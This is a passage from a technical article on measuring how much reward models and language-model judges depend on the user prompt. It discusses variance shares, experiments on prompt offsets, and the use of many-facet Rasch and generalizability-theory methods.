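The prompt can substantially affect the averages even when the share barely changes in the generic-instruction test. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the share went from 0.45 to 0.44, but the correlation between the prompt averages with and without the real prompts was only 0.13. The averages were about as spread out as before, but different prompts had the high ones. For Tulu-3-8B-RM, the correlation was 0.81, so the averages largely carried over.

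On HelpSteer, the correlation between the prompt means and the average human ratings also fell, from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The means probably lost information about how well the responses answer each prompt, which no reward model can assess without seeing the prompt.

The human share was not close to zero on every dataset. On HelpSteer it was 0.26, against 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen reward models and language-model judges. Each HelpSteer response had only one rater, and the resulting noise adds to the variance within prompts. Correcting for it gives a human share of 0.32 to 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of a single rater, so much of the gap between humans and models on that dataset may be due to noise. On HelpSteer2 the correction makes almost no difference. The two datasets had different raters, responses and rating procedures, and Modrzejewski and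 Radzikowski can't say which explains the different human shares.

The training objective has some effect on the clustering. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter network on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, the share averaged 0.54 with the Bradley–Terry loss and 0.33 with regression on ratings. One would expect a lower share with regression if it constrains the prompt means, but part of the difference came from other training settings, since the Bradley–Terry share was 0.41 with the settings of the regression runs.

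### Predicting the prompt mean

Pairwise training does not determine the offset, but the prompt means of real reward models are far from arbitrary. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, math and coding. Five language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and three reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scored the responses. For each combination of language model and reward model, Hasanaliyev and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the average score from an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

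The formulas explained between 22 and 59 percent of the variance in average scores on held-out prompts. Some of this came from differences between the four categories. Within math, the results ranged from 34 percent to worse than guessing the average.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a single scale for all of them may be easiest for a network to learn. Also, some responses, such as refusals, may lose under almost any prompt, which gives different prompts a common reference point.

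The average reward for a prompt depends on how well the language model handles the prompt as well as on the reward model's offset, so a predictable average doesn't by itself show that the offset is predictable. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions for routing, sending each prompt to the language model likely to do best for the cost. All the predictions for one prompt share the reward model's offset, so it cancels when the router compares them. Routing still gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than using a single language model, so the predictions must contain more than the offset.

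### Training on correct and incorrect prompt means

If prompts' mean ratings contain real information about quality, teaching them to a reward model should help it filter data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses. They trained the same network with three versions of the regression loss above. All three kept the first term, which concerns differences between responses to one prompt. The second term used each prompt's correct mean rating in one version and the mean rating of a randomly chosen other prompt in another. The third version had no second term.

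They then scored the responses to 1,123 new prompts and kept the top 30 percent of the whole pool. The table gives averages over five training runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Target for the prompt mean | Mean rating of kept responses | Pairs in the right order within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| Permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| Omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |

Random selection would give 2.850 and perfect selection 3.808. The correct targets improved the kept set by 0.111 points over permuted targets and by 0.118 over no targets, and they did better in every run. The gain over random selection was about 30 percent larger with the correct targets than with none. At 0.6 billion parameters, the improvements were similar, at 0.122 over permuted targets and 0.095 over no targets.

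The version without prompt means was best at ordering responses within a prompt, but it selected the worst set at 1.7 billion parameters. A developer who picked a reward model by pairwise accuracy, as common benchmarks encourage, would have picked the wrong one for selecting the set.

Training on absolute judgments doesn't guarantee better filtering, though. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to predict levels of user satisfaction. In their test, it scored satisfactory responses above unsatisfactory ones across different prompts much more reliably than models trained on pairs did. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to select HelpSteer responses, the selected responses had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for their six main reward models.

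### Subtracting the prompt mean

Another experiment adjusted the reward models' scores without changing the models. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write twelve reference responses. They scored these with the reward model and subtracted the average from the scores of the four original responses to that prompt. The subtraction cannot change any ranking within a prompt, but it removes most of the score differences between prompts.

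Selecting the top 30 percent of responses after the subtraction, rather than before it, lowered the mean rating for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from 3.27 to 2.94. Random selection would give 2.83, so the subtraction removed about three quarters of the benefit of using that reward model. It replaced half of the selected responses, and the added responses had a mean rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones removed.

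The reason is that some prompts have better responses than others. When the reference models answer a prompt well, the original responses to it tend to be good too, so subtracting the reference average penalizes good responses for having an easy prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only a fraction of the average, using separate prompts to choose the best fraction, which was zero in all but one case.

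The effect appeared in more than one dataset and type of model. Two closed language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points on HelpSteer. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, the pass rate of the selected responses fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, the losses were smaller, and one of the six reward models had no loss.

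It is unclear whether better-rated data leads to a better language model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data filtered with and without the subtraction and could not detect a difference between the models.

### Removing the offset for reinforcement learning

For the reason given earlier, removing the offset should do no harm in reinforcement learning, and it may reduce noise in training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that it can also keep a response in the wrong format from winning. A reward model reads the prompt and response as one sequence, so in their view it tends to learn an offset for the prompt together with the usual format of its responses. If requests for tech articles have a high offset, a tech article may win even when the user wanted something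 else. In one of their examples, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scores a tech article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15).

A true prompt offset can't cause this error, since it would be the same for both texts. If a format gets the same bonus on every prompt, that bonus is part of the context-blind score.

Wang and colleagues' remedy adds an output that predicts the average score from the prompt alone. During training, a penalty pulls the scores of both responses toward this prediction, and after training the developer subtracts the prediction from the rewards. With this method, the advertisement scored higher than the tech article (−4.19 versus −5.76). But subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt can't reorder two responses to the same prompt, so the improvement must come from the change in training. When the prediction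 lies midway between the two scores, the penalty equals half the squared gap between them, so it discourages large gaps of any kind.

That may explain why the results are mixed. After reinforcement learning with the new rewards, a 7-billion-parameter language model gained about 2 points on two of four benchmarks, stayed level on another and lost slightly on the last. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 3.09 to 2.98, although a version that also corrected for response length reached 3.67. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons dropped from 90 to 74 percent.

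## What the many-facet Rasch model can say about prompt use

Subtracting a prompt's difficulty from a score is also the basic step of the many-facet Rasch model. Test designers use the model to give examinees measures that don't depend on which questions they answered or who marked them. If we treat responses as examinees and user prompts as questions, that independence describes a reward model that ignores the prompt.

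### The equation and its scale

Suppose rater j gives examinee n a rating on item i, using ordered categories such as 1 to 5. The model is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability of rating k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower rating. θ_n is the examinee's proficiency, δ_i is the item's difficulty, and α_j is the rater's severity. The threshold τ_k is the difficulty of getting a k rather than a k − 1, whoever the examinee and rater are.

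For example, take an examinee with a proficiency of 2, an item with a difficulty of 0.5, a rater with a severity of 1 and a threshold of 0 between two adjacent ratings. The log-odds of the higher rating over the lower one are 0.5, so when the rater gives one of these two ratings, it is the higher one 62 percent of the time. With a rater whose severity is 2, this falls to 38 percent.

All four quantities are in log-odds units. In the Council of Europe chapter, Eckes's most severe and most lenient raters differ by 4.64 units, so an essay's odds of getting the higher of two neighboring grades are about 100 times greater with the lenient rater. On the test's scale from 2 to 5, the expected grade for an average essay would be 3.00 from the severe rater and 4.23 from the lenient one.

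Raw averages can hide such differences. Two of the raters gave average grades of 3.45 and 3.48, but their severities were 1.83 and −1.02. The first was much stricter but happened to mark better essays.

The scale has no natural zero, so Eckes sets the average rater severity, the average criterion difficulty and the sum of the thresholds to zero, and leaves the examinees' measures unconstrained.

### Linking

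Eckes can compare two raters who marked different essays only because other raters marked some of the same essays as each of them. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* explains that if two groups of raters and examinees have no such overlap, their measures lie in different frames of reference. Facets, a widely used program for these models, still reports measures for both groups, but according to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, this is one of infinitely many equally likely solutions.

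Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* gives an example in which each candidate answers only one of seven essay prompts. Mary scores higher than George, but she may be the better writer or may have had the easier prompt. Having the same raters mark the essays for every prompt doesn't show which explanation is right. If the organizers assigned prompts at random, an analyst can assume that each group of candidates has the same average ability and attribute the remaining differences to the prompts. Alternatively, the analyst can assume that the prompts are equally difficult.

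Reward-model scores under original prompts are nested in the same way, but neither assumption is safe for them. Nobody assigns finished responses to prompts at random, and setting every prompt's average response quality to the same value amounts to subtracting the prompt mean, which made the selected responses worse in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments. Donor prompts provide a better link because responses written for different prompts are then scored under the same prompt.

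### Infit and outfit

Once an analyst has estimated the measures, the model gives an expected rating and a variance for every combination of examinee, item and rater. Two statistics summarize how far the actual ratings depart from these expectations:

- Outfit = average of (observed − expected)² / variance
- Infit = Σ(observed − expected)² / Σ variance

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Higher values mean the ratings are less predictable than the model implies, and lower values mean they are more predictable. Outfit is highly sensitive to isolated surprises, such as a weak student's correct answer to a very hard question. Infit gives more weight to questions near the student's level. Linacre (2002), in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, considers values from 0.5 to 1.5 productive for measurement and warns that values above 2 distort it.

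Acceptable infit and outfit values don't rule out an interaction. Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, calculate both statistics for patterns of answers to 16 questions ordered from easiest to hardest. One student gets the first four right, the next four wrong, the next four right and the last four wrong. Linacre and Wright label this pattern "special knowledge", yet its outfit is 0.9 and its infit is 1.3.

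### Treating responses as examinees

The mapping closest to the question of prompt neglect treats each response as an examinee, each prompt as an item and the reward model as the rater. An analyst scores every response under many prompts, sorts the scores into categories and fits

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_y − δ_x − α_j − τ_k

For two responses under the same prompt, the log-odds differ by θ_y1 − θ_y2. The prompt's difficulty, δ_x, cancels, so under this model the better response has the same advantage under every prompt. In the terms used earlier, θ_y is the context-blind part, −δ_x is the prompt offset, and the context-sensitive part is zero.

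When the items are unrelated user prompts, good fit therefore suggests that the reward model orders the responses the same way whatever the user asked, which is a sign of prompt neglect. In a school test, good fit is usually desirable because it suggests that the questions measure the same ability.

To allow for a context-sensitive part, the analyst adds a *bias term* for each combination of prompt and response:

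log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_y − δ_x − α_j + φ_xy − τ_k

A positive φ_xy means the response does better under that prompt than its overall measure would predict. According to Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation*, Facets first estimates the main measures and holds them fixed. To estimate the interaction terms, it then adds up the residuals for each combination and converts the sum into log-odds units, roughly by dividing it by the statistical information in those ratings. Winsteps recommends this analysis partly because a small systematic bias may not show up in the summary fit statistics.

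Testing a single bias term requires a lot of data. In Eckes's essay test, one rater gave an examinee a total of 12 points on three criteria when the Rasch model predicted 9.1. The estimated bias was 3.57 log-odds units, enough to make a below-average examinee look strong, but with only three ratings it was not significant at the 5 percent level. A reward model gives only one score for each combination of prompt and response, so an individual bias term can't be tested.

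One solution is to use one term for a group of combinations. Eckes does this to check whether any rater treated female and male examinees differently, and finds no evidence that any did. For a reward model, one term could cover all simple explanations scored under prompts that ask for something a child can understand. The analyst has to choose the groups in advance, so this approach can miss interactions the analyst didn't anticipate.

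Poor fit is harder to interpret than good fit. In the earlier grid where responses lost 6 points under the wrong prompt, the match effect alone would make the Rasch model fit badly, even though the preference within each pair never changed.

Fitting the model separately to the responses written for each original prompt avoids this problem. Any points that all these responses lose under a donor prompt then become part of that donor's difficulty. The remaining misfit reflects differences between the responses, including the ranking interaction.

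Published studies with a similar layout usually have another facet in place of the prompt. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) treats summaries as examinees, dimensions of quality as items, and people or language models as raters. Its equation has no term for the article being summarized, so it cannot separate a generally well-written summary from one that suits its article.

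*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses rubric criteria as items. Each prompt has its own rubric, and the model estimates a response's quality only relative to that rubric. This may be useful for producing rewards, but it can't show how much of a response's quality would carry over to other prompts, because the same response isn't scored under them.

### Treating language models as examinees

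An analyst could instead treat the language models that write the responses as examinees. Each one writes a new response to every prompt, as a student writes a new essay on every topic. Then θ is a language model's proficiency, and δ is how hard it is to get a high reward on a prompt.

These estimates can help compare language models, but they don't show whether the reward model uses the prompt. Suppose a reward model gives one point per 100 words and ignores everything else. Language model A writes 600 words for an essay prompt and 300 for an email, and B writes 400 and 100. A gets 6 and 3 points, while B gets 4 and 1. A's two-point advantage is the same on both prompts, so these scores fit an additive model perfectly.

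A reward model that carefully checked each response against its prompt could produce exactly the same scores if A really did write better answers.

Misfit doesn't show whether the reward model uses the prompt either. A reward model that only counts words can still rank language models differently on different prompts. If A writes 600 words for the essay and 100 for the email, while B writes 400 and 300, A wins on the essay and loses on the email. This interaction can appear as misfit, but it comes from how the language models change their text with the prompt.

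### Treating prompt conditions as raters

With only one reward model, the severity α is a constant. Adding 1 to α and to every θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst can set α to zero without losing generality.

One reward model can look stricter than another merely because its arbitrary zero is in a different place. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that even with enough comparisons, estimated rewards converge to the true ones only up to an additive constant.

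Severity is more useful if the analysis treats the same reward model as three raters, which score responses with the original prompt, with no prompt and with a donor prompt. These raters share a network and a zero point, so a difference in severity shows how much changing the prompt raises or lowers the scores on average.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) do something similar with the order of questions. They had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions, which ranged from the sentiment of a comment to whether it called for genocide. They then reversed the order and estimated a second severity for each model, keeping the measures of the comments and questions fixed at values from human ratings. Four of the nine models became significantly more severe, meaning less likely to choose the more hateful answer. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal cut the odds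 of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers by 46 percent.

A shift in the average score doesn't show whether rankings change. Suppose two reward models both give two responses to the same prompt scores of 6 and 2 when the prompt is included. Without it, one model gives them 4 and 0, and the other reverses their order with 1 and 3. In both cases the average drops from 4 to 2, so removing the prompt adds 2 units of severity.

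The first reward model prefers the same response with and without the prompt, and all its bias terms are zero. The second reverses its preference when the prompt is removed. With the prompt, its bias terms are +1.5 for the first response and −1.5 for the second, and without the prompt the signs are reversed. The analyst therefore needs the bias terms for the interaction between response and prompt condition to detect a change in ranking.

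Both responses in a pair should get the same donor prompt. Otherwise, a bias may appear to lower one response's score when the cause is a donor with a low offset.

Bias terms can also arise without any change in ranking. If removing the prompt halves every gap between responses, the best responses' scores fall more than average and the worst responses' scores fall less. The basic Rasch model can only represent this through bias terms, because it assumes that all raters distinguish good responses from bad equally well. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets this ability vary between raters. With prompt conditions as raters, such a model could separate a general shrinking of the gaps from changes that affect particular responses.

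### When invariance is a fault

Eckes considers invariance the most important advantage of Rasch models. If the data fit the model, an examinee's measure stays the same whichever items and raters an analyst uses to estimate it.

A reward model's ranking of responses should be invariant when a user rewords a request, but it often needs to change when the user asks for something else. A model that ranks responses the same way under unrelated prompts would look excellent in a standard Rasch analysis, even though its rankings could not reflect which response answers the prompt.

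Sachdeva and Boudol explain that Rasch analysts require the data to fit the model, rather than the other way round, and treat poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct. On this view, the context-blind equation is a fixed baseline that doesn't have to describe a good reward model, because departures from it show where the prompt makes a difference.

The reply works only if the analyst keeps the misfitting prompts. Test designers often revise or drop questions that fit badly. Dropping user prompts for the same reason would remove the ones that change the ranking, so the reward model would appear to use the prompt less than it does.

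Large interactions also undermine the main measures. Niu, Bradley and colleagues emphasize in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that the desirable properties of these models depend on good fit. If a reward model makes heavy use of the prompt, θ_y is only an average over the prompts in the study and does little to predict how the response will score under a new one.

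An interaction isn't always a sign of good judgment, either. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated 126 bias terms between language models and the groups targeted in the comments, and 82 were significant. For instance, all nine language models found hateful content in comments about Muslims more readily than expected. Similarly, a reward model might favor responses that repeat words from the prompt. That preference would depend on the prompt, but it could lead the model to score a poor answer highly.

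### The link to Bradley–Terry

The psychometrician David Andrich showed in 1978 that the Rasch model and the Bradley–Terry rule lead to the same equation for comparing two items. Zermelo documented the rule in 1928, before it had its current name, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023).

To see the connection, imagine that a judge gives each response a separate pass or fail. Let the log-odds of a pass be a + b(y), where a is the prompt offset and b(y) is the strength of the response. If the two verdicts are independent, then

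P(only y1 passes) = e^(a + b1) / [(1 + e^(a + b1))(1 + e^(a + b2))]

P(only y2 passes) = e^(a + b2) / [(1 + e^(a + b1))(1 + e^(a + b2))]

Now consider only the cases where exactly one response passes. The denominators cancel, and so does the factor e^a:

P(y1 is the one that passes) = e^(b1) / (e^(b1) + e^(b2)) = σ(b1 − b2)

This is the Bradley–Terry rule. If the strengths are 1 and 0 and exactly one response passes, it is the first response 73 percent of the time, whether the prompt offset is 0 or 2.

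In Andrich's *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, the person who judges the items has the role that the prompt offset has here. Andrich discusses the psychologist Louis Thurstone's observation that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both of two handwriting samples. When the judge gives a separate verdict on each sample, an analyst removes the effect of mood with the calculation above. Direct comparison removes it by design, because the judge reports only which sample is better.

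However, comparing two responses doesn't remove the interaction between prompt and response, so the context-sensitive parts of the two scores remain in the log-odds. Andrich mentions that a person may particularly like one of the objects being compared, and thinks such preferences are less likely with test items. Similar interactions are to be expected between user prompts and responses, as between the question about South Africa and the reply "Cyril Ramaphosa". A paired-comparison Rasch model with one strength per response leaves these interactions out, so it describes a context-blind judge. Training a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't impose this restriction, because the network can give the same response a different score under each prompt.

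Comparative judgements also need linking. McGrane notes in *Rasch analysis of comparative judgements* that the comparisons must connect all the objects, or their relative positions are undetermined. Comparing responses only within prompts leaves the responses to different prompts in unconnected groups, so the prompt offset can't be determined.

### Splitting the scores without categories

Rasch models for ratings turn ordered categories into measures on a log-odds scale. Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss already give scores on that scale. To apply a rating model, an analyst would have to sort scores such as −4.23 and −8.41 into a few categories and then estimate thresholds to recover a continuous scale, which discards information for no obvious benefit. The linear split r = μ + a + b + c gives the counterparts of prompt difficulty, response measure and bias term directly from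 the scores.

The Rasch model is more useful when a language-model judge gives grades or pass/fail verdicts. If two responses have log-odds of passing of 1 and −1, they pass 73 and 27 percent of the time, a gap of 46 percentage points. A prompt that adds 4 to both log-odds raises the pass rates to 99 and 95 percent, which narrows the gap to 4 points. Prompt and response therefore interact in the raw pass rates but not on the log-odds scale, so some apparent context sensitivity may be just a ceiling effect.

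### Two traditions compared

Generalizability theory and many-facet Rasch measurement can start from the same ratings, but they answer different questions.

| | Generalizability theory | Many-facet Rasch model |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | A variance for each source of differences | A measure and standard error for each response, prompt and rater |
| Ratings | Numbers to add and average | Ordered categories on an underlying scale |
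| Ideal raters | Interchangeable | Self-consistent, even if some are stricter |
| Interaction | A variance component | Misfit or bias terms |
| Generalizing to new prompts | Part of the analysis if prompts are a random sample | Relies on the measures staying invariant |

Generalizability theory suits the question of how much of the judgment ignores the prompt, because it estimates shares of variance. A Rasch analysis is better for finding the particular prompts or responses behind a result. An analyst can also compute a variance from its bias terms, but has to allow for estimation error. In an example from Winsteps, the bias terms for a set of judges have a standard deviation of 0.47 and an average standard error of 0.32. Subtracting the squared standard error from the squared standard deviation leaves a variance of about 0.12, so the biases themselves have a standard deviation of about 0.34.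 A few extreme scores can make even the corrected figure too high.

Some models combine the two approaches. In *Reducing attenuation bias in regression analyses involving rating scale data*, Glas, Jorgensen and ten Hove (2024) analyze data on 34 teachers whom four raters assessed on six occasions, using 35 questions with four answer categories. They use an item response model, a broader class that includes Rasch models, to convert the answers into a continuous score for each combination of teacher, rater and occasion. They then use generalizability theory to split the variance of these scores into main effects and interactions. They estimate both parts together, so the uncertainty of the scores carries over into the variance components.

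This method could estimate V(b) and V(c) for a judge that answers several rubric questions, with responses in place of teachers and prompts in place of occasions. But it requires the questions to work the same way under every prompt. Under a donor prompt, a response should score much lower on "Does it answer the request?" but not on "Is it polite?" A single underlying score would mix the two, so it may be better to analyze such questions separately.

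The model by Mignemi and colleagues relaxes another assumption, that a rater is equally severe toward every subject. It gives each rater a separate bias toward each subject and estimates how much these biases vary. It can also let a rating depend on the subject the rater assessed just before, which matters for people but not for a reward model that scores each text on its own.

The many-facet Rasch model also estimates how much each item's difficulty varies from subject to subject, which is more relevant to prompt use. If the items are prompts and the subjects are responses, this gives a separate context-sensitive variance for every prompt. An analyst could then see whether a reward model uses the prompt for, say, factual questions but ignores it for creative writing. If the responses were written for different prompts, this variance would include the match effect, so the analyst would again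 have to compare responses written for the same prompt.

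## Which measurement assumptions hold for a reward model

Generalizability theory and Rasch measurement both place conditions on the data. Wright (1991), in *Scores, Reliabilities and Assumptions*, preferred to call these conditions "specifications" rather than "assumptions". A reward model satisfies some of them better than any human rater could and violates others.

### A fair sample of prompts

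In a writing test, the investigator treats the topics as a random draw from a large universe of possible topics. Lee and Harris call two tests drawn this way "randomly parallel forms". Any topic could go to any student.

Each response was written for a particular prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a model to scores under original, donor and generic prompts, with an extra term for the original prompt. That term was the largest, 4 to 18 times as large as the response effect.

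Pairing a response with its original prompt can raise its score even when the donor prompt is almost identical. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score the same responses under two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic attribute, such as race. Responses written for the "white" version scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" version. Responses written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" version, but by only 0.153. The average of these two figures, 0.242, is the difference between the prompt offsets. Half the difference between the two figures, about 0.09, is the match effect.

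If an analyst treats the original as just another prompt, the context-blind share depends on the number of donors. In the earlier example, a reward model prefers one response by 4 points under the original prompt and by 1 point under any donor. The share is 47 percent with one donor, 57 percent with five, and 86 percent with fifty, because comparisons between two donors, where the preference stays the same, come to outnumber those with the original. The remedy is to calculate the share only from comparisons between the original prompt and a donor, and to report comparisons between donors separately.

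The investigator also has to choose the universe of donors. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used several kinds, including random prompts, random prompts of similar length, the most similar prompts in the dataset, and new prompts on a related task. The context-blind share means something different for each kind of donor.

| Donor prompts | What a high context-blind share means |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Rewording the request rarely changes the ranking, as one would hope |
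| Minimal edits | The edited detail has little effect on the ranking, which may or may not be right |
| Related tasks | The ranking stays similar when the user wants something else on the same subject |
| Random prompts | The ranking stays similar when the request is unrelated |

The choice of donors also affects the match effect. For example, scores from the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B fell by an average of 3.65 standard deviations with random donors and 1.90 with donors from related tasks.

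One unsuitable condition can dominate a variance estimate. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared five wordings of the instructions for a multiple-choice test. One wording didn't ask for the answer as a letter, so many answers ran too long and were cut off. Messing excluded it, and the other four accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the estimated accuracy. Including it, with the cut-off answers marked wrong, would have raised that share to 70 percent. An empty prompt among ordinary donors could have a similar effect.

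Generated donors also need checking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a language model to write three paraphrases of each prompt, but 50 of the 519 prompts had no valid set. Those prompts had a median length of 113 words, compared with 40 for the rest, so results for paraphrases describe a universe with fewer long prompts. A second language model rated 90 percent of the accepted paraphrases as preserving the task.

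### Uncorrelated effects and a connected design

Lee and Harris write a test score as a sum of mutually uncorrelated effects, so the variances of the effects add up to the total variance. The design of a human test largely keeps the effects uncorrelated. If every student answers every question, strong students can't get easier questions than weak students.

Scores under original prompts don't have this protection, because prompts with a high offset may also tend to have responses with a high context-blind part. Suppose the offset and the average context-blind part of a prompt's responses each have a variance of 1. Together they contribute a variance of 2 to the prompt means if they are uncorrelated, 3 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1 if it is −0.5.

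Responses vary systematically with their prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 single-turn prompts into a longer and a shorter half. ArmoRM's scores were 0.33 standard deviations lower for responses to the longer prompts. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the difference was 0.53, so it can't have come from the offset alone. Human ratings of the two halves were nearly the same.

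Assigning donors at random keeps responses uncorrelated with the offsets of the prompts they are scored under. Choosing the most similar prompts as donors makes them correlated again, because code is scored under requests for code and poems under requests for poems. The offset still cancels when two responses share a donor, so this correlation doesn't affect the context-blind share, but it can bias estimates of the match effect.

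Similar donors can also disconnect the design. If code responses are scored only under coding prompts, and recipes only under cooking prompts, the analyst can't tell from the data whether the code responses have a higher context-blind part or the coding prompts have a higher offset. A few random donors for each response will usually connect the groups. One common prompt for all responses will usually connect them too, if the analyst assumes that it doesn't favor either group.

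### Random error

A reward model that outputs a number gives almost exactly the same score when it scores the same response twice, whereas a teacher who marks the same essay twice may give it two different grades. The differences that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski saw when they changed hardware make up at most about 0.04 percent of the variance, so the residual in a full grid is almost entirely interaction.

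This consistency causes trouble for Rasch models, which need some randomness. Wright's specifications say that data should "stochastically approximate" a single order of persons and items, so a strong student should usually, but not always, do better than a weak one. To see what happens without exceptions, suppose a reward model prefers response y1 to y2 under all ten prompts in a study. If d is the difference between their measures, the probability of this result under the Rasch model is

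σ(d)^10

This is 0.62 for d = 3, 0.94 for d = 5 and 0.9995 for d = 10. It keeps rising as d grows, so the best-fitting difference is infinite. Adding a penalty for large values gives a finite answer, but the answer depends on the penalty.

If y1 wins under only nine of the ten prompts, the estimate is log(9/1), or 2.2. The single reversal keeps the estimate finite, and because a reward model has almost no noise, that reversal is nearly always an interaction between response and prompt. The log-odds unit therefore depends on how context-sensitive the reward model is, and responses appear further apart when the prompt changes their ranking less often. Multiplying every score by 10 would leave the estimate at 2.2.

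Infit and outfit have the same difficulty, because they compare the residuals with what chance would produce. A value near 1 for a human rater means that the residuals are about as large as ordinary inconsistency would produce. A reward model has no such inconsistency, so a value near 1 means that the effects of the prompt happen to be about that large.

Treating the prompts as random gives the probabilities a different meaning. "A 90 percent chance that y1 wins" then means that y1 wins under 90 percent of the prompts in the universe of prompts. This interpretation is valid, but it describes variation among prompts, not the reliability of the rater.

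The log-odds interpretation of Bradley–Terry scores depends on the choices of the people who supplied the comparisons. It may hold for responses to the kinds of prompts in the training data. There is little reason to trust it for responses paired with unrelated prompts, because few annotators have compared, for example, two answers about South Africa as replies to a request for a pancake recipe.

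### Judges that vary from run to run

Language-model judges that sample their answers do have random error, which biases the context-blind share downward. Let s² be the variance of a score over repeated runs. Errors in different cells are independent, so they don't affect the average of D(x) × D(x′), which gives V(h), but they add s² to the estimate of V(k). Suppose V(h) is 1, V(k) is 0.2 and s² is 0.9. The true share is 83 percent, but one run per cell would give an estimate of 48 percent, and averaging three runs would give 67 percent.

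Repeated runs, such as the three per cell that Anand used, give an estimate of s² from the spread within each cell. Subtracting s² divided by the number of runs from the estimate of V(k) removes the bias. The runs should cover the full range of prompts, since noise can vary greatly by topic. In Messing's study of language models judging the safety of responses, the variance between runs was 0.001 for specialized advice and 0.033 for sex crimes.

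Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word, is not a substitute. Messing notes that this hides the judge's uncertainty without removing it, and cites a study in which the standard deviation of accuracy between runs still reached nine percentage points.

When the software gives the probability of each rating, a better option is to calculate the judge's expected rating. If a judge gives a 4 with 60 percent probability and a 5 with 40 percent probability, its expected rating is 4.4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for three open judges and averaged ten sampled ratings for two closed ones.

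### Equal intervals

Variance components treat a gap of 1 point as the same size anywhere on the scale. Test designers have long worried about this, and Lee and Harris warn that a nonlinear change of scale can markedly alter the results. The problem is just as serious for reward models. Suppose one of them gives these scores to two responses written for the same prompt:

| Scoring prompt | y1 | y2 | Gap |
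|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The gap is larger under prompt B, so there is an interaction. V(h) is 1 × 2 / 2 = 1, V(k) is (1 − 2)² / 4 = 0.25, and the context-blind share is 80 percent.

In base-2 logarithms, the scores are 0 and 1 under prompt A, and 1 and 2 under prompt B. The gap is 1 under both prompts, so the interaction is zero and the share is 100 percent.

Whether the original or the logarithmic scale is right depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-n selection needs only their order, so it gives no reason to prefer either scale. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so the sizes of the gaps between them matter. For reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the original scale has a further advantage, because equal gaps represent equal log-odds of an annotator's preference. Taking logarithms would destroy that property, and is impossible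 when scores are negative.

With real scores, changing the scale can change the between-prompt variance share a lot or not at all. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated this share from the original scores and again after replacing each score with its rank in the whole dataset. On HelpSteer2, the share stayed at 0.53 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. It rose from 0.57 to 0.68 for a reward model trained on ratings, and from 0.32 to 0.46 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model acting as a judge. The judge's most probable rating was the maximum of 5 for 69 percent of the responses, so its scores had little room to differ near the top of the scale.

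An increasing transformation cannot change which of two scores is higher. If the scores under prompt B were 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 4, y2 would score higher under prompt A and y1 under prompt B, even after taking logarithms, squares or ranks. The *reversal rate*, the proportion of response pairs that change order between two scoring prompts, is therefore a useful check on the context-blind share.

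If gaps are normally distributed, a share of 80 percent implies that about one pair in five will reverse. If only 5 percent of pairs do, much of the apparent ranking interaction consists of gaps that grow or shrink without changing sign. In the example with gaps of 4 points and 1 point, the share of 47 percent implies a reversal rate of 34 percent, but no pairs reverse.

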